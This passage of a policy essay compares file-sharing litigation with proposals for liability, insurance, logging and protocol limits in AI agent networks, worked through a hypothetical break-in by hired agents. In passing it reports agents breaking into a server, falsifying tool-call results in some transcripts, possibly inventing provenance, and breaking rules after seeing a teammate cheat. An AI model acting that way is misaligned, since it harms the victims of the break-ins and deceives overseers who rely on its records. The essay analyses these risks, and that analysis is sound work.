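The evidence is better for the shutdown of Megaupload, which involved no lawsuits against users. Megaupload stored files on its own servers and let people share links to them, so it was closer to Napster than to BitTorrent. The U.S. government closed it in January 2012 in a criminal case.

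Danaher and Smith (2013), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied digital sales and rentals of films after the Megaupload shutdown. To separate the shutdown's effect from other changes that winter, they compared 12 countries by the share of internet users who had visited Megaupload the month before, as World IP Review's *Study reports higher online film sales since Megaupload demise* (2013) explains. Sales rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected if the shutdown had increased them. *Gone in 60 Seconds* puts the increase in three major studios' digital revenue at between 6.5% and 8.5%.

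The studios supplied the data, but the method is sound and the effect is believable. The study doesn't show that the whole film industry gained. Another study covered cinema takings for 1,344 films in 49 countries. An early version found that the shutdown slightly reduced takings overall, though not always by a statistically significant amount, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research*. Films on more than 500 screens seemed to benefit. One possible explanation is that people who watch a small film illegally tell their friends about it, while a blockbuster doesn't need the publicity.

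The closest equivalent to Megaupload in agent networks is a gateway like BeeNet's. Closing it would stop a great deal of activity at once. The study is less useful for predicting what would happen if a government tried to close an open protocol.

### What happened to investment

Lawsuits can also discourage people who were never going to break the law. For a 2012 article, the law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 people, many of them founders or senior executives of technology companies and record labels. Many said that investors had avoided digital music after the Napster ruling because they feared being sued. This testimony is useful, but the crash in technology shares in 2000 may also have deterred investors, and entrepreneurs whose companies failed have a reason to blame the law.

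In 2008, by contrast, a federal appeals court allowed the cable company Cablevision to offer a video recorder that stored customers' programs on Cablevision's computers. The economist Josh Lerner compared investment in American and European cloud-computing start-ups before and after the decision, and estimated in 2011 that it had brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. The comparison with Europe helps rule out worldwide trends as the cause, but not other differences between the two markets.

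Together these findings support Justice Breyer's worry in *Grokster* that legal uncertainty discourages lawful inventions, but they do not show that every ruling against a supplier has this effect. A clear ruling that a registry of agents must remove listings for stolen passwords might reassure the registry's investors, because they could easily estimate the cost of complying.

### Cheaper than a lawsuit

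Legal music services are the main alternative explanation for any decline in file sharing. Apple opened its iTunes music store in April 2003, five months before the first RIAA suits against users, and sold most songs for 99 cents. By late 2008, American sales of digital tracks had passed a billion a year, up 28% on the year before. But the record industry's international trade group estimated in 2008 that people still made 20 unauthorized downloads for every one they bought.

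Danaher, Smith and two colleagues used a dispute between NBC and Apple to test the effect of legal supply separately from enforcement. After NBC took its television programs off iTunes in December 2007, they found that piracy of those programs rose by about 11% compared with programs from other networks. NBC had not changed how it pursued pirates, so the most likely explanation is that some people had bought the programs only because it was easy.

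Legal services and enforcement are partly competing explanations, but they also depend on each other. Closing Megaupload could increase digital film sales only because people had somewhere to buy or rent films. It is also easier to sell a song for 99 cents if the free version comes with viruses and some risk of a lawsuit. Subscription services such as Spotify, which reached the United States in 2011, later made paying about as convenient as piracy. The lawsuits may have given these services time to develop, but another five years of lawsuits without such services would probably have achieved much less.

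### The alternatives of 2003 and 2004

Lawyers and economists argued about better options while the cases were going on. Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, asked when it is efficient to make a supplier pay for its customers' infringement. In their view the case for doing so is stronger if:

- the infringement does a lot of harm
- the product's lawful uses are worth little
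- the supplier can cheaply reduce infringement without spoiling the lawful uses
- suing the supplier is much cheaper than suing the infringers.

The list is good, but its last condition assumes that suing the supplier will work. Copyright owners who won against one BitTorrent supplier would still have faced all the others. The third condition is the most useful for agents because it separates a registry that can delete a dangerous listing from an author who left the project years ago.

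In *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation* (2004), Lemley and Reese objected that when a court shuts down a network, lawful users lose it too. They preferred cheaper ways to act against infringers, such as punishing a few heavy uploaders severely enough to deter the rest, or creating a quick tribunal for simple cases, modelled on the system for internet domain name disputes. The RIAA lost money on its own campaign, which supports their point that ordinary lawsuits cost too much. But its mistaken suit against a grandmother whose Macintosh could not run the file-sharing software shows the danger of handling cases too quickly. Congress created a small-claims board for copyright in 2020, though defendants can refuse to take part.

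Some senators wanted stronger rules against suppliers. In June 2004, after a federal judge had ruled for Grokster without a trial, they introduced the Induce Act, which would have made anyone who "intentionally induces" infringement liable. Critics said the wording could cover the iPod, the TiVo video recorder and the "forward" button in email programs. After protests from technology companies and the public, the bill never left committee. In 2005, the Supreme Court adopted a narrower inducement rule in *Grokster*.

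The most ambitious proposals would have let people share files and paid artists through levies or taxes. In 2003 the law professor Neil Netanel proposed a levy of about 4% on products and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access, music players and blank discs. People could copy and share works for noncommercial purposes, and copyright owners would divide the money according to how often people used each work. The Harvard law professor William Fisher proposed a similar system in his 2004 book *Promises to Keep*, in which a government office would register recordings, estimate how often people played them and pay their creators from taxes.

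Either scheme would have ended most lawsuits against users and removed the reason to design around the law. But people who never downloaded a song would have paid for those who did, and a musician could have run a computer all night to inflate the count. Congress adopted neither. Subscription streaming later did something similar by private agreement. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, people who don't want music pay nothing, and the service divides much of the money according to what people play.

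### Would agent networks respond in the same way?

The answer depends on who causes the harm and what they want from the network.

| | File sharing | Agent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Millions of small losses, mostly to large companies | Fewer but larger losses, which can fall on anyone |
| Human wrongdoer | The user who copied the file | Possibly nobody |
| Who profits | Users save money, and software companies sell advertisements | Deployers get work done, and agents' owners and node operators earn fees |
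| Can victims see the harm? | Yes, by searching the network for their own works | Often only afterwards, and not how it happened |
| Cost of leaving | Almost nothing | Potentially high for an agent with a good reputation |
| Lawful substitute | Paid downloads and streaming | A safer network for honest users, but nothing for fraudsters |

The lesson about design is the one that applies most directly to agent networks. If keeping control of a protocol exposes its author to liability, some authors will give up control, and other people will copy their code. Writing the software is even easier in 2026 than it was for Felten, because AI agents can write most of it. If a court shuts down a popular agent protocol, compatible versions will probably appear, as they did after AOL withdrew Gnutella.

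The lesson that users move to the network with the fewest restrictions is less certain to apply to agent networks. When Kazaa, BearShare and iMesh added filters, they lost users to programs without them, because the filters blocked the songs people wanted. The bicycle firm wanted a price comparison, which it can still get on a network that stops agents from breaking into servers. Honest firms might even pay more for a network that screens its agents, but they will leave if the screening also blocks half their ordinary jobs. People running scams will leave any network that screens them.

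Switching registries may also be harder than switching file-sharing programs was, since Kazaa users who switched kept all their songs. The freelancer's agent might have 4,000 completed jobs and good reviews on one registry and have to start from nothing on another. A registry with a large share of the work could therefore insist on safety rules, at least until a rival lets agents bring their reviews with them.

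Suing the people who use the network would also have different effects. A teenager with 900 songs on Kazaa knew what they were doing and could stop. The bicycle firm's owner did not know about the break-in, so the threat of a lawsuit could only make him choose and instruct agents more carefully. That threat would be more serious for him than for most file sharers, because he could owe $900,000 and lose his business. Deployers may therefore respond better to liability than file sharers did, if they know what precautions to take.

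But victims of agents are less likely to sue than the record labels were. The labels owned thousands of popular songs and expected people to keep copying them, so it made sense to lose money on lawsuits that would scare others out of copying. They could also find defendants by searching for their own songs. The supplier may suffer only one break-in, has a log that leads to a rented computer, and gains nothing from deterring attacks on other companies. If its lawyers expect to spend $300,000 to recover $60,000 from the bicycle firm, it probably won't sue.

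## Proposals tested against the file-sharing record

Lawyers, engineers, insurers and politicians have proposed rules that might give a victim like the bicycle supplier a better chance of recovering its loss. The file-sharing lawsuits suggest five questions to ask about each of them:

1. Does it reach someone able to pay? The record labels collected about $3,500 from a typical file sharer.
2. Does it reach someone able to prevent the harm? Napster could block a song, but the programmers who wrote Gnutella could not.
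3. Does it survive a redesign, a copied codebase or a move abroad? The company that took over Kazaa in 2002 was registered in Vanuatu.
4. Does it spare lawful use?
5. Can a victim prove the case? The owner of *The Cobbler* could trace an internet address but not the person who had used it.

### Making the deployer pay regardless of fault

The simplest proposal, from the online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, responds to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves, regardless of the precautions they took. A court would first ask who deployed the model, then whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. If the wrong requires intent, the court would look for it in the AI's behavior, even if no human had any.

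The proposal covers crimes as well as claims for money. A reader commenting on the post objects that a dog's owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten somebody. That is a good reason to drop the criminal half, and a civil rule is enough for the supplier to get its money back.

The closest file-sharing precedent is the liability of BitTorrent users, who infringe copyright by uploading a film whether or not they know it is unlawful. The labels easily won cases against such users but struggled to make any money from them. Similarly, the freelancer and the foreign software company would owe the supplier $900,000 whether or not they had been careless, but the money would be no easier to collect. The bicycle firm might owe nothing, because its own agent only hired two others, and hiring them would not be a wrong if a person did it.

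Someone could avoid liability under the rule by setting up a company with $3,000 in the bank to run the software, but not by copying the software, since whoever runs a copy is liable for it. The word "deploy" is also hard to apply in a decentralized network. Under the post's proposal, Google is liable if it runs somebody else's model on its own hardware, but not if it rents the hardware to the model's developer. The volunteers in the bicycle case did something in between, and a carelessly drafted rule could leave someone who earns a few cents an hour owing $900,000.

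The best defence of no-fault liability is that it removes a reason for companies to avoid collecting evidence of danger. Under negligence law, a company that tests its agent and finds a danger has created a document that a victim can use against it. If the company is liable regardless of fault, the test results don't add to its liability. A victim would also avoid a long dispute about safeguards, such as the one California began on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly testing highly capable models without adequate protection. But *Law at the Speed of AI*, which mentions that lawsuit, warns that strict liability would deter people from using agents at all unless they had some way to manage and insure the risk.

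Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, propose a narrower version. They would apply strict liability to only some AI harms and require insurance for certain uses, because the people responsible may otherwise be unable to pay.

### A shield for authors and a cut-off duty for operators

A shield for protocol authors would work in the opposite direction, by removing a defendant. The Lummis–Wyden bill offers one to blockchain developers without control, but only against money-transmission rules. A version that covered claims for damages could work like this:

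1. The author asks the court to dismiss the case early and shows that she cannot change the running code, exclude an agent or halt the network.
2. The victim may answer that she promoted the harmful use, secretly kept a key, or gave up control because she knew about attacks and wanted to avoid dealing with them.
3. If the victim has no evidence of this, the case ends before the author has spent much on lawyers.

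Without the second step, the shield would have protected Grokster and StreamCast, which could not block their users but had courted infringers.

The best argument for the shield is that victims would lose very little. An author who left three years ago is unlikely to have $900,000, and a judgment against her would not remove any copies of the protocol. Lawful users would gain, since more people would publish useful code. The shield would pay the supplier nothing, but the main argument against it is that file-sharing companies already had a reason to give up control, and the shield would strengthen that reason for everyone who writes an agent protocol.

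Registries and gateways keep some control, so a liability shield would not cover them. The obvious model for these operators is the DMCA's notice system, combined with the *Napster* rule that an operator must act on specific knowledge. The victim would send the operator the agent's name or the job number, with evidence such as server log entries. The operator would suspend the agent and tell its owner, who could contest the notice. An operator that complied would owe nothing, while one that ignored a valid notice would pay for the harm done afterwards.

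Some of the DMCA's details would need to change. When a user contests a notice, a host normally has to restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued. That delay is tolerable for a holiday video with a pop song in the background, but it could ruin a freelancer who lives on an agent's fees. The DMCA makes people liable for knowingly false notices, and an agent network would need at least that much protection against false notices from rivals.

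In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest a useful distinction between certified and uncertified agents that operate a person's existing accounts on websites such as shops. An agent that passes checks on security, record keeping and its user's permission would have protected access, and the website could turn away any other agent. Their numerical results come from simulations with assumed values, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work in practice. But a registry could use the same distinction, suspending an uncertified agent on any plausible notice and a certified one only after checking the evidence.

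A notice system can hold people liable if they are able to prevent harm, but only for harm that continues after they receive notice. The supplier in the original bicycle case would recover nothing, but in the version where the attack lasted another day, it could recover that day's $200,000 from a gateway that had ignored its notice. The banned agent could also return under a new name, so this proposal depends on a way to identify agents.

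### Names, records and a presumption

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a handoff record that shows which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. A common identity standard would then connect each agent to its developer.

Much of the technology already exists. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a standard way to trace an agent's actions and tool use. The U.S. standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has described how existing identity standards could be adapted for agents. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, which Srinivasan calls the first from any government to deal specifically with them. She finds that no law requires anyone to use these measures. NIST's standards and Singapore's framework are voluntary, and the foreign software company in the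 bicycle case would have had no reason to adopt them.

Record labels pursuing file sharers could see their internet addresses, but only internet providers knew which customers those addresses belonged to. In December 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the labels could not use the DMCA's quick procedure to get names from Verizon. The labels instead had to sue unnamed people and ask a judge to order disclosure, and even then they learned only who paid for the connection. If an agent registry checked owners' identities at sign-up, the supplier could go straight to the person behind the agent.

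A log is useful only if its owner cannot secretly alter it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, have built a system that makes such changes detectable. After each recorded action, the software computes a short code from the entire record so far, signs it and sends it to the user. Changing any earlier entry would change the code. If agents exchanged such codes at every handoff, the freelancer could produce the 212-character message to the foreign company and prove that nobody had altered it since. Agents should not be able to edit the records either. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

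*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further than a log and proposes a registry that would tie every agent to at least one legal person and let someone revoke the agent's authority. Organizations would deal only with registered agents. This would help a shop that wants to know whose agent is placing an order. It would help the bicycle supplier less, because an agent can guess a password without showing its registration. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, adds tamper-resistant hardware, automatic penalties and a system of judges. But Ruan's foundation is building the network that would provide all this, and simpler networks would not have to adopt it.

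The best argument for identity and logging is that they make every other claim easier to prove. The burden on lawful users is moderate. Handoff messages contain trade secrets, so the registry should hold only the codes and leave the messages with the agents' owners. Some people, such as a journalist researching a violent gang, also have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, so the registry could keep their names sealed until a court asked for them. In the bicycle case, the supplier would get two names and a complete record but would not recover any money.

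Srinivasan's presumption against the developer of the agent that assembled the team could help when the record is missing. The victim would prove that one agent hired the others and that the team caused the harm. The developer would then have to show that someone else should bear the main responsibility.

German courts have been willing to presume that an internet subscriber was the infringer, which American courts refused to do, as the care-home case showed. A German subscriber can avoid the presumption by explaining who else could have used the connection. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against parents who knew which of their children had shared a Rihanna album but would not say. The presumption worked because it put pressure on the people who had the information. That is also the best argument for applying the presumption to agents, since the developer decides whether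 the assembling agent keeps records.

Developers could avoid the presumption fairly easily. One could give the agent away as free software, so that a victim would find only unpaid programmers to sue. Another could add a button labeled "Approve these agents?" The bicycle firm's owner would press it without reading the list, and the developer would argue that a human had chosen the team. A court should ask whether the owner had a real choice, but that would bring back the expensive dispute the presumption was supposed to prevent. Cautious developers might also allow only agents from large companies, which would shut out honest freelancers.

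If a large software company built the firm's agent, the supplier could recover up to $900,000. The supplier would be best off if nobody had kept a log, because a log showing the freelancer's instruction never to come back without the data would help the software company shift the blame to the freelancer, who has much less money.

### What insurers cover now

Insurance could solve the problem of defendants who cannot pay, but many businesses do not know whether their policies cover agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk is in older policies that do not mention AI, which is called silent coverage. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the customer may learn only after an accident that the insurer interprets the policy differently.

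Some insurers are now excluding AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

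- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Most policies may still not contain one, and a lawyer told Jergler that it may not be clear how widely insurers use them until policies come up for renewal. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,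 Marsh CEO Says*).

Cyber insurers, which cover hacking and similar losses, are instead mostly clarifying that existing cover still applies when AI is involved, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Cases without an attacker are harder. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security holes, and the agent uses one of those holes to move through the system and expose customer data. Because the agent had permission to be on the network, the incident may not meet the policy's definition of a security event. If an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, some insurers may also treat the loss as outside cyber cover.

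The bicycle supplier is in a better position than that company because outsiders broke into its server. If it has an ordinary cyber policy, the insurer would probably pay for the repairs and lost orders up to the policy's limit. The insurer could then sue the people responsible, and might find that more worthwhile than the supplier would because it expects similar losses in the future.

The bicycle firm and the owners of the hired agents would need liability cover. Specialist AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, far more than this case requires, but Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. They also recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying AI model, because three companies supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. This exclusion makes sense for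 the insurer, but it could leave the bicycle supplier without a payout if the freelancer's insurer blamed the open-weight model. Trout and colleagues admit that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's failure from a mistake in setting it up. They leave open how policies should treat harm that emerges from interactions among several agents.

### Deposits, compulsory insurance and a fund

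Hua and colleagues propose a deposit that pays out automatically when an agent breaks a promise. In their example, the provider of an email agent promises that it will write only to people on a list:

1. The provider records the promise on a blockchain and deposits one ether, with a payout of 0.1 ether for each proven violation.
2. The agent's software records its actions and sends the user a signed code after each one.
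3. A user who discovers a violation files a claim and puts down a smaller sum, which the user loses if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the record doesn't match the codes, the user wins.
5. The verifier runs a program that checks the record against the promise, and the deposit pays any valid claim.

The best argument for a deposit is that the user doesn't need a lawyer or the provider's goodwill. The ordinary alternative is weak because the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited what they owed a customer to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Hua and colleagues tested the system on three collections of agent runs. It caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs with violations, and in 79.8% after they made the agents record permissions and actions more clearly. It also wrongly reported violations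 in 6.7% of the runs without them, or 7.4% with the clearer records. If users challenged 1,000 innocent runs, an honest provider would lose about 70 of the challenges.

The deposit would not help the bicycle supplier, because only registered parties to a session can claim. The system also does not cover handoffs to agents outside its logging. Letting outsiders claim would fix the first problem, but the freelancer would still have to lock up $900,000 to cover one break-in, and someone with that much money is unlikely to rent out an agent for small fees. Xu suggests that agents without assets could put up their reputation as collateral instead. Losing it might hurt the agent's business, but it would not pay for the supplier's server repairs.

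Insurance handles rare, large losses better because many people share them. If one hired agent in 2,000 caused a $900,000 loss each year, the average cost would be $450 per agent, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Weil and colleagues compare compulsory AI insurance to car insurance, which guarantees victims minimum protection from drivers who could not otherwise pay. Registries and gateways could enforce the requirement by refusing agents without an insurance certificate, but an agent that found its customers elsewhere would remain uninsured.

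Insurance may make owners less careful. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests using an agent's interaction logs to set premiums, so that owners with better safeguards pay less. Insurers have also made products safer directly. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. In 1996 it published a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparks, and the American electrical code soon required such breakers. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to Trout and colleagues, though the breakers were surely not the only reason. Trout and colleagues argue for a much larger AI insurance market, and many of them work for insurers and brokers who would profit from one, but the electrical example does support their case.

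A compensation fund would pay victims directly, regardless of who was at fault. Weil and colleagues mention such a proposal for self-driving cars, under which injured people could bypass the courts. The nearest file-sharing idea was Netanel's levy, which would have paid copyright owners from a charge on everyone. If a network handled 100 million jobs a year, and five break-ins each left $900,000 in losses that nobody else would pay, a charge of 4.5 cents a job would cover them. That is trivial on a $5 job but would nearly double the price of a 5-cent one, so the charge should be a percentage of the job's price.

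The fund's best feature is that the supplier would only have to prove its loss and that agents on the network caused it. Its worst feature is that careful deployers would pay for reckless ones. Weil and colleagues similarly criticize no-fault insurance for giving people less reason to prevent accidents. After paying the victim, the fund should therefore be able to sue whoever was at fault.

### Limits in the protocol and the filter Napster had to run

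Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that liability is not enough when nobody can find the person behind an agent or that person cannot stop it. They would build the rules into the protocol, so that a forbidden action fails instead of leading to a lawsuit. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not the driver has read the traffic laws.

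They give as examples two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain that don't require a court or company to intervene. ERC-8004 creates registries for agents' identities, reputations and test results. An agent that doesn't register cannot build a reputation there, and other agents using the registries won't find it. ERC-8183 holds the payment for a job until an evaluator approves the work. An optional check can block a job's funding if the agent's reputation is too low.

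In the bicycle case, these limits would apply to the hiring and the payment but not to the break-in, since the supplier's server is not part of the protocol. The freelancer's agent might have had too poor a reputation to be hired. If not, the evaluator would have received accurate stock figures and probably approved them. A better limit would be to release payment only if the agents showed where each figure came from. An honest evaluator could then refuse figures from a page behind a login, and the agents would have less reason to break in.

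Napster had to run a limit of this kind after Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered it in March 2001 to block the record companies' songs. The companies had to give Napster each song's title and artist and the name of at least one matching file on the system. Napster then had three business days to block the song. It first filtered by file name, so users misspelled the names or wrote them in pig Latin. Napster moved to software that recognized a recording by its sound, and turned off file sharing in July 2001 while it worked on the problem. It said the new filter blocked more than 99% of the listed songs. Patel told it to stay offline until it could block all of them. The Ninth Circuit upheld her order in March 2002, and Napster went bankrupt that June.

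Every search on Napster passed through the company's own index, which gave its filter an advantage that most agent protocols lack. Honest deployers have less reason than Napster's users to evade a limit, but their agents might work around it anyway. An agent that needs proof of where a figure came from, for example, could invent it. In Vaid's experiments, agents usually broke an explicit rule to finish the job after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted.

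Patel's standard would also be a mistake for agents. If protocols had to stop every break-in before they could operate, none would operate, and lawful users would lose them. Judge Wilcox's order in the Kazaa case is the better model because it accepted that a filter would miss some infringement.

Hu and Rong acknowledge two weaknesses. Agents can move to a network with looser rules, and the people who write a protocol's limits may have great power without being accountable to anyone. They think the first problem is manageable because fewer people build networks than run agents. Gnutella's quick reappearance after AOL withdrew it suggests that this is too optimistic. Letting users challenge and change the rules would partly solve the second problem, but users could then also remove them.

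### The supplier's $900,000 under each proposal

The table shows each proposal applied by itself to the original case. The rows for deposits, insurance and a fund assume that the network's registries or gateways enforce them.

| Proposal | Reaches someone able to pay? | Reaches someone able to prevent it? | Survives copying or a move abroad? | Spares lawful use? | Can the supplier prove it? | What the supplier gets |
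|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer liable regardless of fault | Rarely | Yes, the hired agents' owners | Copying, but not a move abroad | Mostly, if owners can insure | Yes, once it finds the owners | Whatever the two owners can pay |
| Shield for authors | No | No | Yes, but it rewards giving up control | Yes | No claim to prove | Nothing from a shielded author |
| Notice and cut-off | Sometimes, a gateway | Only after a notice | Poorly | Yes, if false notices carry a penalty | Yes | Nothing, or $200,000 if the attack continues |
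| Identity and logs | No | Indirectly | Only where a network requires them | Mostly, with some loss of privacy | Much more easily | Two names and a record |
| Presumption against the assembling agent's developer | If a large company built it | Yes | No, if the agent is free software | Partly, since small owners may lose work | Yes, unless the developer rebuts it | Between nothing and $900,000 |
| Deposit | Only up to the deposit | Yes, the agent's provider | No | Mostly | Not as an outsider | Nothing |
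| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes, through premiums | Only where a network requires it | Yes, if premiums are low | It must still prove liability | Up to the policy limit |
| Compensation fund | Yes | No | Only where someone collects the charge | Yes, at a small cost | Yes | Up to the fund's limit |
| Limits in the protocol | No | Partly | Poorly | If the limits allow some errors | No claim to prove | Nothing, but the break-in is less likely |

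Insurance and a fund are the only proposals in the table that reliably provide money to compensate victims. Neither does much to prevent a break-in unless someone also identifies the agents and charges more for the dangerous ones.

### Proposals that need one another

Shielding authors from liability is much easier to justify if there is also a fund to compensate victims. Without one, the supplier could recover nothing from the author and would have nobody else able to pay. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Insurers pay for it and ultimately pass the cost on to all insured drivers. A similar fund could compensate the victims of agents whose deployers are anonymous.

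But the shielded author could not collect the money. She qualifies for the shield because she has no power over the network, so she cannot add a charge to every job. Registries, gateways and companies that host models would have to collect it instead. This is justified because they earn money from a protocol whose author the law has excused. They would reasonably object to paying for harm on parts of the network they never touched, so the amount they have to cover each year should be capped.

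The shield also conflicts with limits in the protocol. If the foundation adds an emergency pause after the break-in, it gains the power to halt the network and could lose the shield for trying to make the network safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying that a power an author can use only to stop harm does not count as control. The author would then be liable only for ignoring a specific and credible warning. This exception should not cover a key that can also raise fees or move users' money.

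No-fault liability needs insurance for the reason *Law at the Speed of AI* gives, and insurance also works better with no-fault liability. If the supplier had to prove carelessness, the freelancer's insurer could dispute it for years. Under a no-fault rule, the supplier would only have to prove that the insured agent took part in the break-in, and handoff logs would help with that. Insurers would also use the logs to set premiums and decide whether an exclusion applied.

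Suppose a registry lists only agents with an identified owner and $500,000 of insurance, the owners are liable regardless of fault, and a fund covers unpaid losses up to $1 million. If both hired agents were insured, each insurer would pay $450,000 and the supplier would recover its full $900,000 loss. If the freelancer's policy had lapsed, the foreign company's insurer would pay $500,000, and the fund would pay the remaining $400,000 and could try to recover that amount from the freelancer.

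An unregistered network would be cheaper because its agents would pay no premiums and no charge, so the bicycle firm might be tempted to hire there. It would be less tempted if the law made a deployer liable for any hired agent whose owner it could not identify. The supplier would then have a simple claim against the firm, but it would still collect only $60,000 unless the firm had insurance or the fund also covered harm by unregistered agents. Covering such harm would be unpopular with the owners who had registered and bought insurance. But if the fund refused, the supplier would be left with a loss of $840,000 because the agents that broke into its server were unregistered.
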